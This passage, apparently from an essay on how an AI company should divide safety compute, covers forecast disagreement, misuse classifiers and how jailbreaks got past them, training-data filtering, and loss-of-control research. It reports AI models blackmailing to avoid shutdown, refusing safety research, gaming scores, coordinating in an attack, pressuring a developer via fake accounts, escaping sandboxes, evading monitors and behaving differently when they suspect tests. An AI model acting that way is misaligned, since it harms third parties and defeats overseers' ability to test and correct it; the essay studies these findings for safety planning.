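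The earlier example with two risks shows how much this could change a budget. The company had 100 units of compute, and each risk had 10 units of existing effort. Suppose the heavier risk is loss of control, with a weight of 60 based on the worried group's probability, and the other risk has a weight of 30. The worried group would give loss of control 70 units, but the sceptics would give it none, because their probability lowers its weight to 0.36.

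A company that took the ordinary average of the two probabilities would get about 10 percent and give loss of control 50 units. If it used the geometric mean, the square root of their product, it would get 1.5 percent and give loss of control only 6 units. Both methods are common. The ordinary average fits better if the company wants to minimise expected harm and thinks each group has an even chance of being right, but the result then depends almost entirely on the worried group's number.

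Surveying more people would help only up to a point. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters can agree on how risks rank while disagreeing about how likely they are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts gave an 8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2050, while superforecasters gave 1.5 percent. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* points out that both groups nevertheless thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

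### Who answers and what they are asked

Researchers have reasons to rate their own fields highly. They probably chose those fields because they thought the work mattered, and they may benefit if funders agree. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more for both importance and tractability. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how many of these areas were the respondents' own.

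The evidence from Saeri and colleagues is more mixed. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity among those who knew the subject and 8th among everyone's top concerns, so these specialists seem to have been less worried about it than other respondents. Large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were among the five most common top concerns, but neither was among the five risks that specialists rated most severe. A company might therefore give misinformation a larger share of the budget if it relied on everyone's top concerns rather than specialists' severity ratings.

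Both samples also overrepresent some groups. About four-fifths of Saeri's experts worked in North America or Europe, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk worry more about it than other experts do.

People may also answer a question about importance as if it were about the value of additional effort. Someone might give a grave risk a lower rating because many others already work on it, or because they think nothing can be done. The ratings would then partly reflect neglectedness and tractability, and a company that multiplied them by its own estimates of those two factors would be counting both factors twice. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about importance and tractability separately, but they couldn't rule it out.

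Readers can mistake a ranking of risks by danger for a list of where to spend next. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. If returns to effort are logarithmic, this rule is best only when all the risks are equally tractable and "effort" includes everyone else's work as well as the organisation's own.

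### How accurate the forecasts have been

Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Most participants in the biological risk study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people in a laboratory. In a 2025 trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

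| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Median of all forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small enough that this could be chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much current models would help. But it does show that a high score on a virology test need not lead to success in the lab. A company that estimated misuse risk from test scores alone could give misuse too much compute.

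The results did not change the forecasters' views much. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their answers also moved closer together. The forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately had started with a median of 0.18 percent, not far from everyone else's.

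The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Accuracy on short-term questions is still only weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophes. An event with a 0.3 percent annual risk happens on average once in 333 years, so a year without one doesn't show whether the risk is 0.3 percent or 1.5 percent. No one can fully check a pair of forecasts with and without safeguards, because only one of the two situations will happen.

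A company could get around part of this problem by asking forecasters about experiments it can run. For example, it could ask how many novices would succeed at the laboratory tasks with a classifier using its present compute, and how many with one using twice as much, and then test both. Parry and colleagues supply a rough way to convert the result into risk. When they asked forecasters to imagine that a later trial found 25 percent of novices succeeding with AI, instead of about 5 percent, the median estimate of annual outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, or about 0.02 percentage points for each additional point of success. The main difficulty would be the size of the trial, because doubling a classifier's compute might change the success rate by only a point or two, and 153 people are far too few to detect that.

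## What compute buys against misuse

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much compute a safeguard against misuse uses and how well it works. The safeguard is a set of classifiers covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within about a year, Anthropic cut the compute needed to run them by more than 90%, with no sign that they became less effective.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

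Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what a model may discuss. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and replies. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak methods, and they use a model to invent further attacks. They fine-tune the classifiers on all these examples and a large pool of harmless requests, which are included to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

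One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the reply as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if that likelihood gets too high. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and retraining the classifiers, without retraining the model they protect.

Sharma and colleagues first offered people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a dangerous subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

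The next version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It cut the success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86 percent to under 5 percent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

The risk of a chemical weapons attack would not fall in the same proportion. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one answer. But making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 percent. This reasoning fails if one method works on every question, which is why Anthropic paid people to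 look for universal jailbreaks.

### The same protection for less compute

Attackers later found that they could get past these classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model reply in coded language that made no sense without the request. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute than the pair it replaced.

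They then reduced the compute it needed in two steps. First, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing a reply. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The final system passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier.

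The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
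| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The system that uses the least compute has the best record, but that record is based on very few serious jailbreaks. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. These results suggest that the system is no weaker than the others, but don't establish that it is stronger. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two separate classifiers, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

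Cunningham and colleagues don't give the latest system's overhead as a share of the compute used to run the protected model. If the previous generation added about 23.7 percent, the figure in the 2025 paper, the latest system adds about 0.8 percent. That estimate applies to one narrow group of subjects. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents also starts with detectors that use little compute, yet its overhead is about 20 percent.

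### What the saving does to the budget

Lowering the overhead of classifiers frees a large part of the safety budget. In Larsen and Dean's second invented set of accounts, classifiers left a company with a 15 percent safety budget 4 points for research and testing. With an overhead of 0.8 percent, they would leave 14.6 points.

Neither paper reports how much compute the research used, but the savings would make up for even a large amount. A company that uses 100 million GPU-hours a year to serve customers would save about 23 million of them every year, and more as traffic grew. The classifiers would then use less than 1 million GPU-hours a year, leaving little more to save, so further research on them should aim to make them harder to fool or extend them to other subjects.

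The weapons risk is as important as before, but protecting against it now takes much less compute, so the company should cover all its traffic. After that, a larger classifier may add little, and closing gaps in coverage would probably help more. For example, Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months.

The worked example in the previous section assumed that half of a company's protection against biological misuse depends on compute. That share now looks too high for running the safeguards, since the system that used the least compute did at least as well as the others. Compute still helps when the design stays the same. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones were consistently harder to fool, as were those trained on more data. Testing may also start to use more compute, because Anthropic's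 automated system for finding jailbreaks can do work that the company previously paid people to do.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Classifiers protect a model only while a company controls it. Once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download the model, run it without classifiers and retrain it. A company can instead try to keep an open-weight model from learning dangerous knowledge.

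In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without material related to biological threats. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and a small classifier then checks the flagged documents. More than 90 percent of documents skip the classifier. They estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

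Researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the models still did poorly on questions about the subject. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

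Filtering uses compute once per model rather than on every request, so the amount does not grow with traffic. Its share of training compute should also shrink as models get larger, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute also depends on model size. With the same data and classifier, filtering would take less than 0.1 percent of the training compute for a model ten times as large. But to remove another subject, a company would have to retrain the model from the start, whereas it can update a request classifier at any time.

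The experiment has large gaps. The models were small, and the test used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtered models could still use the information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. No defence in the study held against someone who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, since each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think attackers would find good training material harder to get than compute.

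Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with hacking. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over it. Moonshot does not appear to have said how much compute the cuts took.

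The effect may have been small partly because the cuts came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training, so it probably kept whatever the base had learned about hacking. A more fundamental reason may be that hacking skill is hard to filter out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in few documents, but hacking draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

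Moonshot's test doesn't show whether someone could restore the missing skill by retraining the model. Its absence also matters little to attackers who can use a different model. Moonshot reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks.

### The threat in late 2026

AI's abilities have grown most visibly in hacking. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two later OpenAI models did so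 in every completed run, without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore measures what attackers could do to an unmonitored company network with a model of this ability and no safeguards.

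Tests on real software and hardware give more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time on another Irregular test, which requires a complete attack, from planning to recovery after failed steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test at the end of 2025.

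These results are a reason to give cyberattacks more weight within misuse, but the classifier studies don't show how much compute it would take to protect against them. Both studies cover weapons, where few people have a good reason to ask the forbidden questions. In cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender testing their own network may make identical requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop the attacker would often stop the defender too.

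OpenAI has dealt with misuse partly by choosing its customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and fix software flaws while staying within limits that its users set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first released the model to a small number of approved customers. Checking who the customers are takes staff time but almost no compute.

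### The limit set by open-weight models

A company's refusals don't affect someone who uses another company's open-weight model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work when government agencies tested it. The value of refusals therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

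The lag still looks large on the hardest tasks. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 ran arbitrary code in none of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

How much harm refusals can prevent depends on how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers could do 80 units of harm a year with the best open-weight model and 100 with unrestricted use of the best proprietary models. If every company with a proprietary model refused every harmful request, the refusals would prevent 20 units. If open-weight models closed half the gap, the same refusals would prevent only 10. A company acting alone would prevent less, because attackers could use a rival's model.

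The same limit applies to biological misuse. The experts who expected safeguards to remove most of the risk added by AI assumed that the leading models would be proprietary.

### Fixing flaws or refusing requests

Repairing a flaw in software protects the software's users from every attacker who would exploit it, whichever model the attacker has. In the example, repairs that halved attackers' success would prevent 40 of the 80 units of harm that refusals can't prevent. Anthropic has tried this approach in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software.

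Refusals also give software owners time to make repairs, but they only postpone attacks if nobody uses that time. If a proprietary model can find a flaw today and an open-weight model will be able to find it in five months, the proprietary model's refusals give the software's owner five months to fix it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and argues that companies and governments should use it to repair weak systems before strong hacking tools become widely available.

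Once classifiers cover a model's traffic, additional compute probably prevents more harm from cyberattacks when used to find and fix security flaws than when used to refuse requests. This is a judgement, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much compute each repair took or how many of the flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

The search itself looks cheap. At $50 a run, $1 million would pay for 20,000 simulated attacks like AISI's, or 2,000 if the typical run cost ten times as much as the quickest. People are more likely to be the bottleneck, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. If a project's volunteers can repair 200 flaws a month and already receive reports of 1,000, more searching adds to the backlog and creates a list that attackers would like to steal. The company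 should then use its compute to write and test repairs.

Safety compute adds more when it protects systems whose owners have little money, such as hospitals or the volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of firms rely on. A bank can buy its own security work, and a company that sells it the service is earning revenue rather than using its safety budget.

With biological weapons, a company can't use compute to repair the human body as it would repair a program, so refusals and filtering remain its main direct contributions. Evidence from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that both take little compute, so the company can give them high priority without a large share of the budget.

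## What compute buys against loss of control

Work on loss of control is harder to evaluate than a misuse classifier, which a company can judge by counting the jailbreaks that get past it. The worst failures would come from models more capable than today's, and the company might not get a second try, so researchers instead measure milder misbehaviour in current models. Some recent methods do well on these measures with very little compute, but it is unclear how far the results apply to stronger models.

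### Training that changes behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several AI companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained later Claude models to behave better. The researchers tested models in three scenarios where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time.

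The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the test, which helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The most efficient examples were quite unlike the test. In these, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around someone's oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude gives careful advice.

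| Training examples | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 percent |
| AI turns down the temptation | 30 million | 15 percent |
| AI turns it down and explains why | about 30 million | about 3 percent |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 percent |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 percent |

Three million tokens is a tiny amount of training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each of a model's parameters. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about an hour and a quarter to train on three million tokens, and about 35 hours to train on the 85 million. Writing the examples, testing the results and trying other versions add to this, but even a thousand times the smaller figure would be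 trivial in a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The researchers were limited mainly by their understanding of what the examples should contain. In the most efficient method, Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave (not the classifier rules of the same name). Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. More text helped in some experiments. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and Kutasov and colleagues expect a larger collection to lower it further.

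Knowing whether the training had worked was also difficult. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A company that trains on its own test can therefore be left with a problem that the test no longer detects.

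Kutasov and colleagues kept the blackmail scenarios out of the later training for this reason. They found that the benefits of the documents and advice lasted through further reinforcement learning. But they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it is doing. The compute this takes varies enormously. The linear probes in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, for example, need almost none.

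In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to break down the activity in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of "features". These are patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or a bug in a program. They thought finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. Anyone who wants a complete list of a large model's features is therefore short of compute.

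The value of a complete inventory of a model's features is less clear. Researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether their tools find it, but they have no list of accidental flaws to check the results against. If the tools find nothing, the model may be safe or the tools may have missed the problem. Researchers can find more features with extra compute, but they still can't tell which explanation is right, so the lack of a good check limits safety decisions more than the lack of compute does.

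Anthropic already uses interpretability in its tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A high score for awareness of testing meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a real choice. Such audits use compute on every transcript and can catch things the model never wrote down.

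### Supervising stronger models

Scalable oversight means helping people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. One method is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides which side is right. If debate works, the judge can reach a correct answer it could not have found alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance that oversight succeeds changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a contest and gave both sides Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in eleven games, oversight succeeded 52 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The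 rates fell further against stronger systems.

These figures account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding stages narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it checks, but it also adds chances of failure, so it doesn't always help. A company can use compute to let the overseer think for longer or to run several overseers at once, but this is worthwhile only if it closes some of the gap. Judging by these results, the overseer's ability limits success more than the number of chips does. The researchers could see who had won each game, whereas a company supervising real research often could not tell whether its oversight had worked.

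### AI agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do this kind of research. Two of its researchers and then nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the student would get 80 percent with perfect teaching, a student that gets 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

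The two people spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. Their work cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22 per agent-hour, including training the models they experimented on.

The experiment used small open models, and the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the result in production, according to The Decoder. The agents also found unexpected ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The main limit here was the lack of a score that predicted success on the models the company sells, rather than a shortage of compute or researchers, since nine agents cheaply produced a near-perfect score.

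### How much compute alignment research could use

People who want to give loss of control a small share of compute can cite results like these. The most efficient training method used a few million tokens, and a whole research project cost $18,000. Theoretical work may need hardly any compute. On this view, loss of control can be the gravest of the four risks even if extra compute does little to reduce it, so a company should respond mainly with staff.

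A more fundamental objection is that today's models can't take over from the people who run them, so experiments can only show how they behave while people are still in charge. A more capable model might behave well in every test because it expects people to correct it if it doesn't, and then act differently once they no longer can. If so, even a thousand more experiments on current models would reveal little about the central problem, which is how a model acts when people can't correct it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that tendencies such as blackmail are not yet a catastrophic risk and that their auditing can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

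The opposing argument is that AI agents will do safety research, and demand for compute will then rise sharply. At $22 an hour, one percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would pay for about 23 million agent-hours, or more than 11,000 years of full-time work. Research on larger models would cost more per hour, and a company could plausibly use all the compute it had.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then using them to work on the rest of the problem. This should be easier than aligning superintelligence directly, because people who could do that unaided could also build these less capable researchers. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, but only if people can evaluate the research, the AI systems don't secretly undermine it, and companies give it enough time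 and resources.

### When automated research would work

Some kinds of research are much easier for people to evaluate than others. The easiest kind tries to raise a measured score, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. Carlsmith calls the next kind "normal science", where researchers ask whether the data fit a hypothesis and what the hypothesis predicts. Studying whether a model's honesty survives further training would be an example. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as an argument that a training method would still be safe for a superintelligence, which people can evaluate mostly just by thinking about it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the kinds that can be checked by experiment or mathematics, and wants agents to use that work to develop better ways of judging conceptual research.

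Until that happens, evaluation limits how far compute can speed up research. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on a project judging whether the results are right. If agents did all the other work instantly, the project would finish five times as fast. Doubling the number of agents after that would not make it any faster, because people would still need the same time to judge the results.

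Capabilities researchers also have to evaluate what their agents produce, so companies have a commercial reason to solve part of this problem. Carlsmith takes some comfort from that but warns that the solution could come too late, after agents have sped up the development of more dangerous models.

Automated research also depends on the agents' honesty. A scheming AI, one that pretends to cooperate while seeking power, could sabotage an experiment or hold back its best ideas. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research.

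When AISI later tested whether models would carry on with sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6. It was also much more likely to misrepresent its own reasoning in its answers. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. A company therefore can't assume that each new model will be a more trustworthy researcher than the last, and should test every model before assigning it safety work.

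The remaining condition is time. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If agents are most useful on tasks with clear answers, they will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, which has fewer such tasks.

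There may be little time to prepare, which strengthens the case for spending early. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Incidents and tests in 2026

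The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave researchers evidence from outside the laboratory. METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published its account in August. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test they were taking. OpenAI could still stop and retrain them, so this was not full loss of control, but the agents had coordinated in a way OpenAI had not intended.

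A Claude model caused a similar incident. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

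Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during other tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents of 2026 to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting network settings takes almost no compute, so a company should do that before it runs more alignment experiments, though it can't count on avoiding every future mistake.

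Finding such incidents can take a lot of compute. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the relevant ones, so it widened the search to about 481 million. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If reviewing each transcript cost ten cents (an invented figure), Claude's review would have cost $920,000, about fifty times as much as the nine agents' research project. Compute was a real limit on this work, and using more of it gave Anthropic a fairly clear answer.

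By November, Anthropic's newest models looked much safer in controlled tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

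If models behaved the same way in real use, a dangerous kind of behaviour would fall by more than 90 percent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 posed a low risk of acting unsafely in high-stakes situations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but thought Anthropic should have treated the model as having crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

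### Models that suspect a test

The models may have behaved better in testing than they would in real use if they suspected they were being tested. In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the rate of misbehaviour in a test, and *a* the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. If the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, its rate in the other cases is

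*m* ÷ (1 − *a*).

Suppose the 96 percent figure also held in Anthropic's sandbox test, where *m* was 3.1 percent. The misbehaviour rate when the model was not suspicious could then be anywhere from zero, if it misbehaved only when suspicious, to 78 percent. The test result alone is therefore consistent with almost any behaviour in real use.

That is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. The audit that cheema describes tried to measure whether suspicion changed the model's choices. It found a clear influence in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Using 43 percent instead of 96 percent would lower the upper limit from 78 to about 5 percent. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or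 by how much.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains why newer models did better than Mythos 5 when tested on the circumstances of the July incident. If training caused the improvement, compute spent on similar training has a high return. If the models had only become better at recognising tests, the same compute might have made them almost no safer.

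A model's own explanation of its behaviour isn't conclusive. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believed the situation was simulated, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

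Researchers also need more runs when a model suspects it is being tested. If it suspects a test in half of all runs, they need 2,000 to get 1,000 in which it doesn't. If it suspects one in 96 percent of runs, they need 25,000. A large company could do that many, but the runs without suspicion might be unusual in other ways, such as being short tasks with nothing worth stealing. More realistic tests would help more than repeating the old ones. Researchers can also study records of real use, most of which aren't tests. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can review them on a large scale.

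Monitoring real use is becoming harder. AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. These results are consistent with Anthropic's 3.1 percent, which measures how often the model left a sandbox without being told to.

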